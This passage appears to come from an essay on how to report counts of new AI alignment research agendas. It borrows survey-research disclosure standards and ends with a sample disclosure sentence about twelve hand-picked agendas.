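Newcomers will probably meet these agendas first in an annual review. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* aims in part to help new researchers get oriented, and it acknowledges that it spent only about two hours on each entry and is not the work of specialists. Two hours is reasonable for a survey of current research but too little to trace where an idea came from, so an older source may exist even if an entry doesn't mention one.

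### Reporting a count

Some of the rules on what pollsters should publish alongside a number make sense for a count of agendas. The latest version of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) also covers studies that classify texts. It requires researchers to disclose how they chose the material, how many people coded it, any estimate of how well the coders agreed, and whether software or AI did some of the coding. For surveys that didn't select people at random, researchers may report a measure of precision only if they describe the model behind it in detail. Otherwise they must state that they are not reporting one.

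A count of new agendas should meet roughly the same standard, and it needs the rule and the closeness threshold as well. All of this fits into one sentence, if a long one. For the combination rule it would read:

We hand-picked twelve theory-driven alignment agendas first stated between 2020 and 2024 as illustrations. Four of them paired a problem with an approach that we did not find together in any single source from before 2019. We counted a source as a match if it asked the same question and gave a similar answer. Looser and stricter matching gave counts from 0 to 11. No second coder checked the verdicts, and we give no margin of error.
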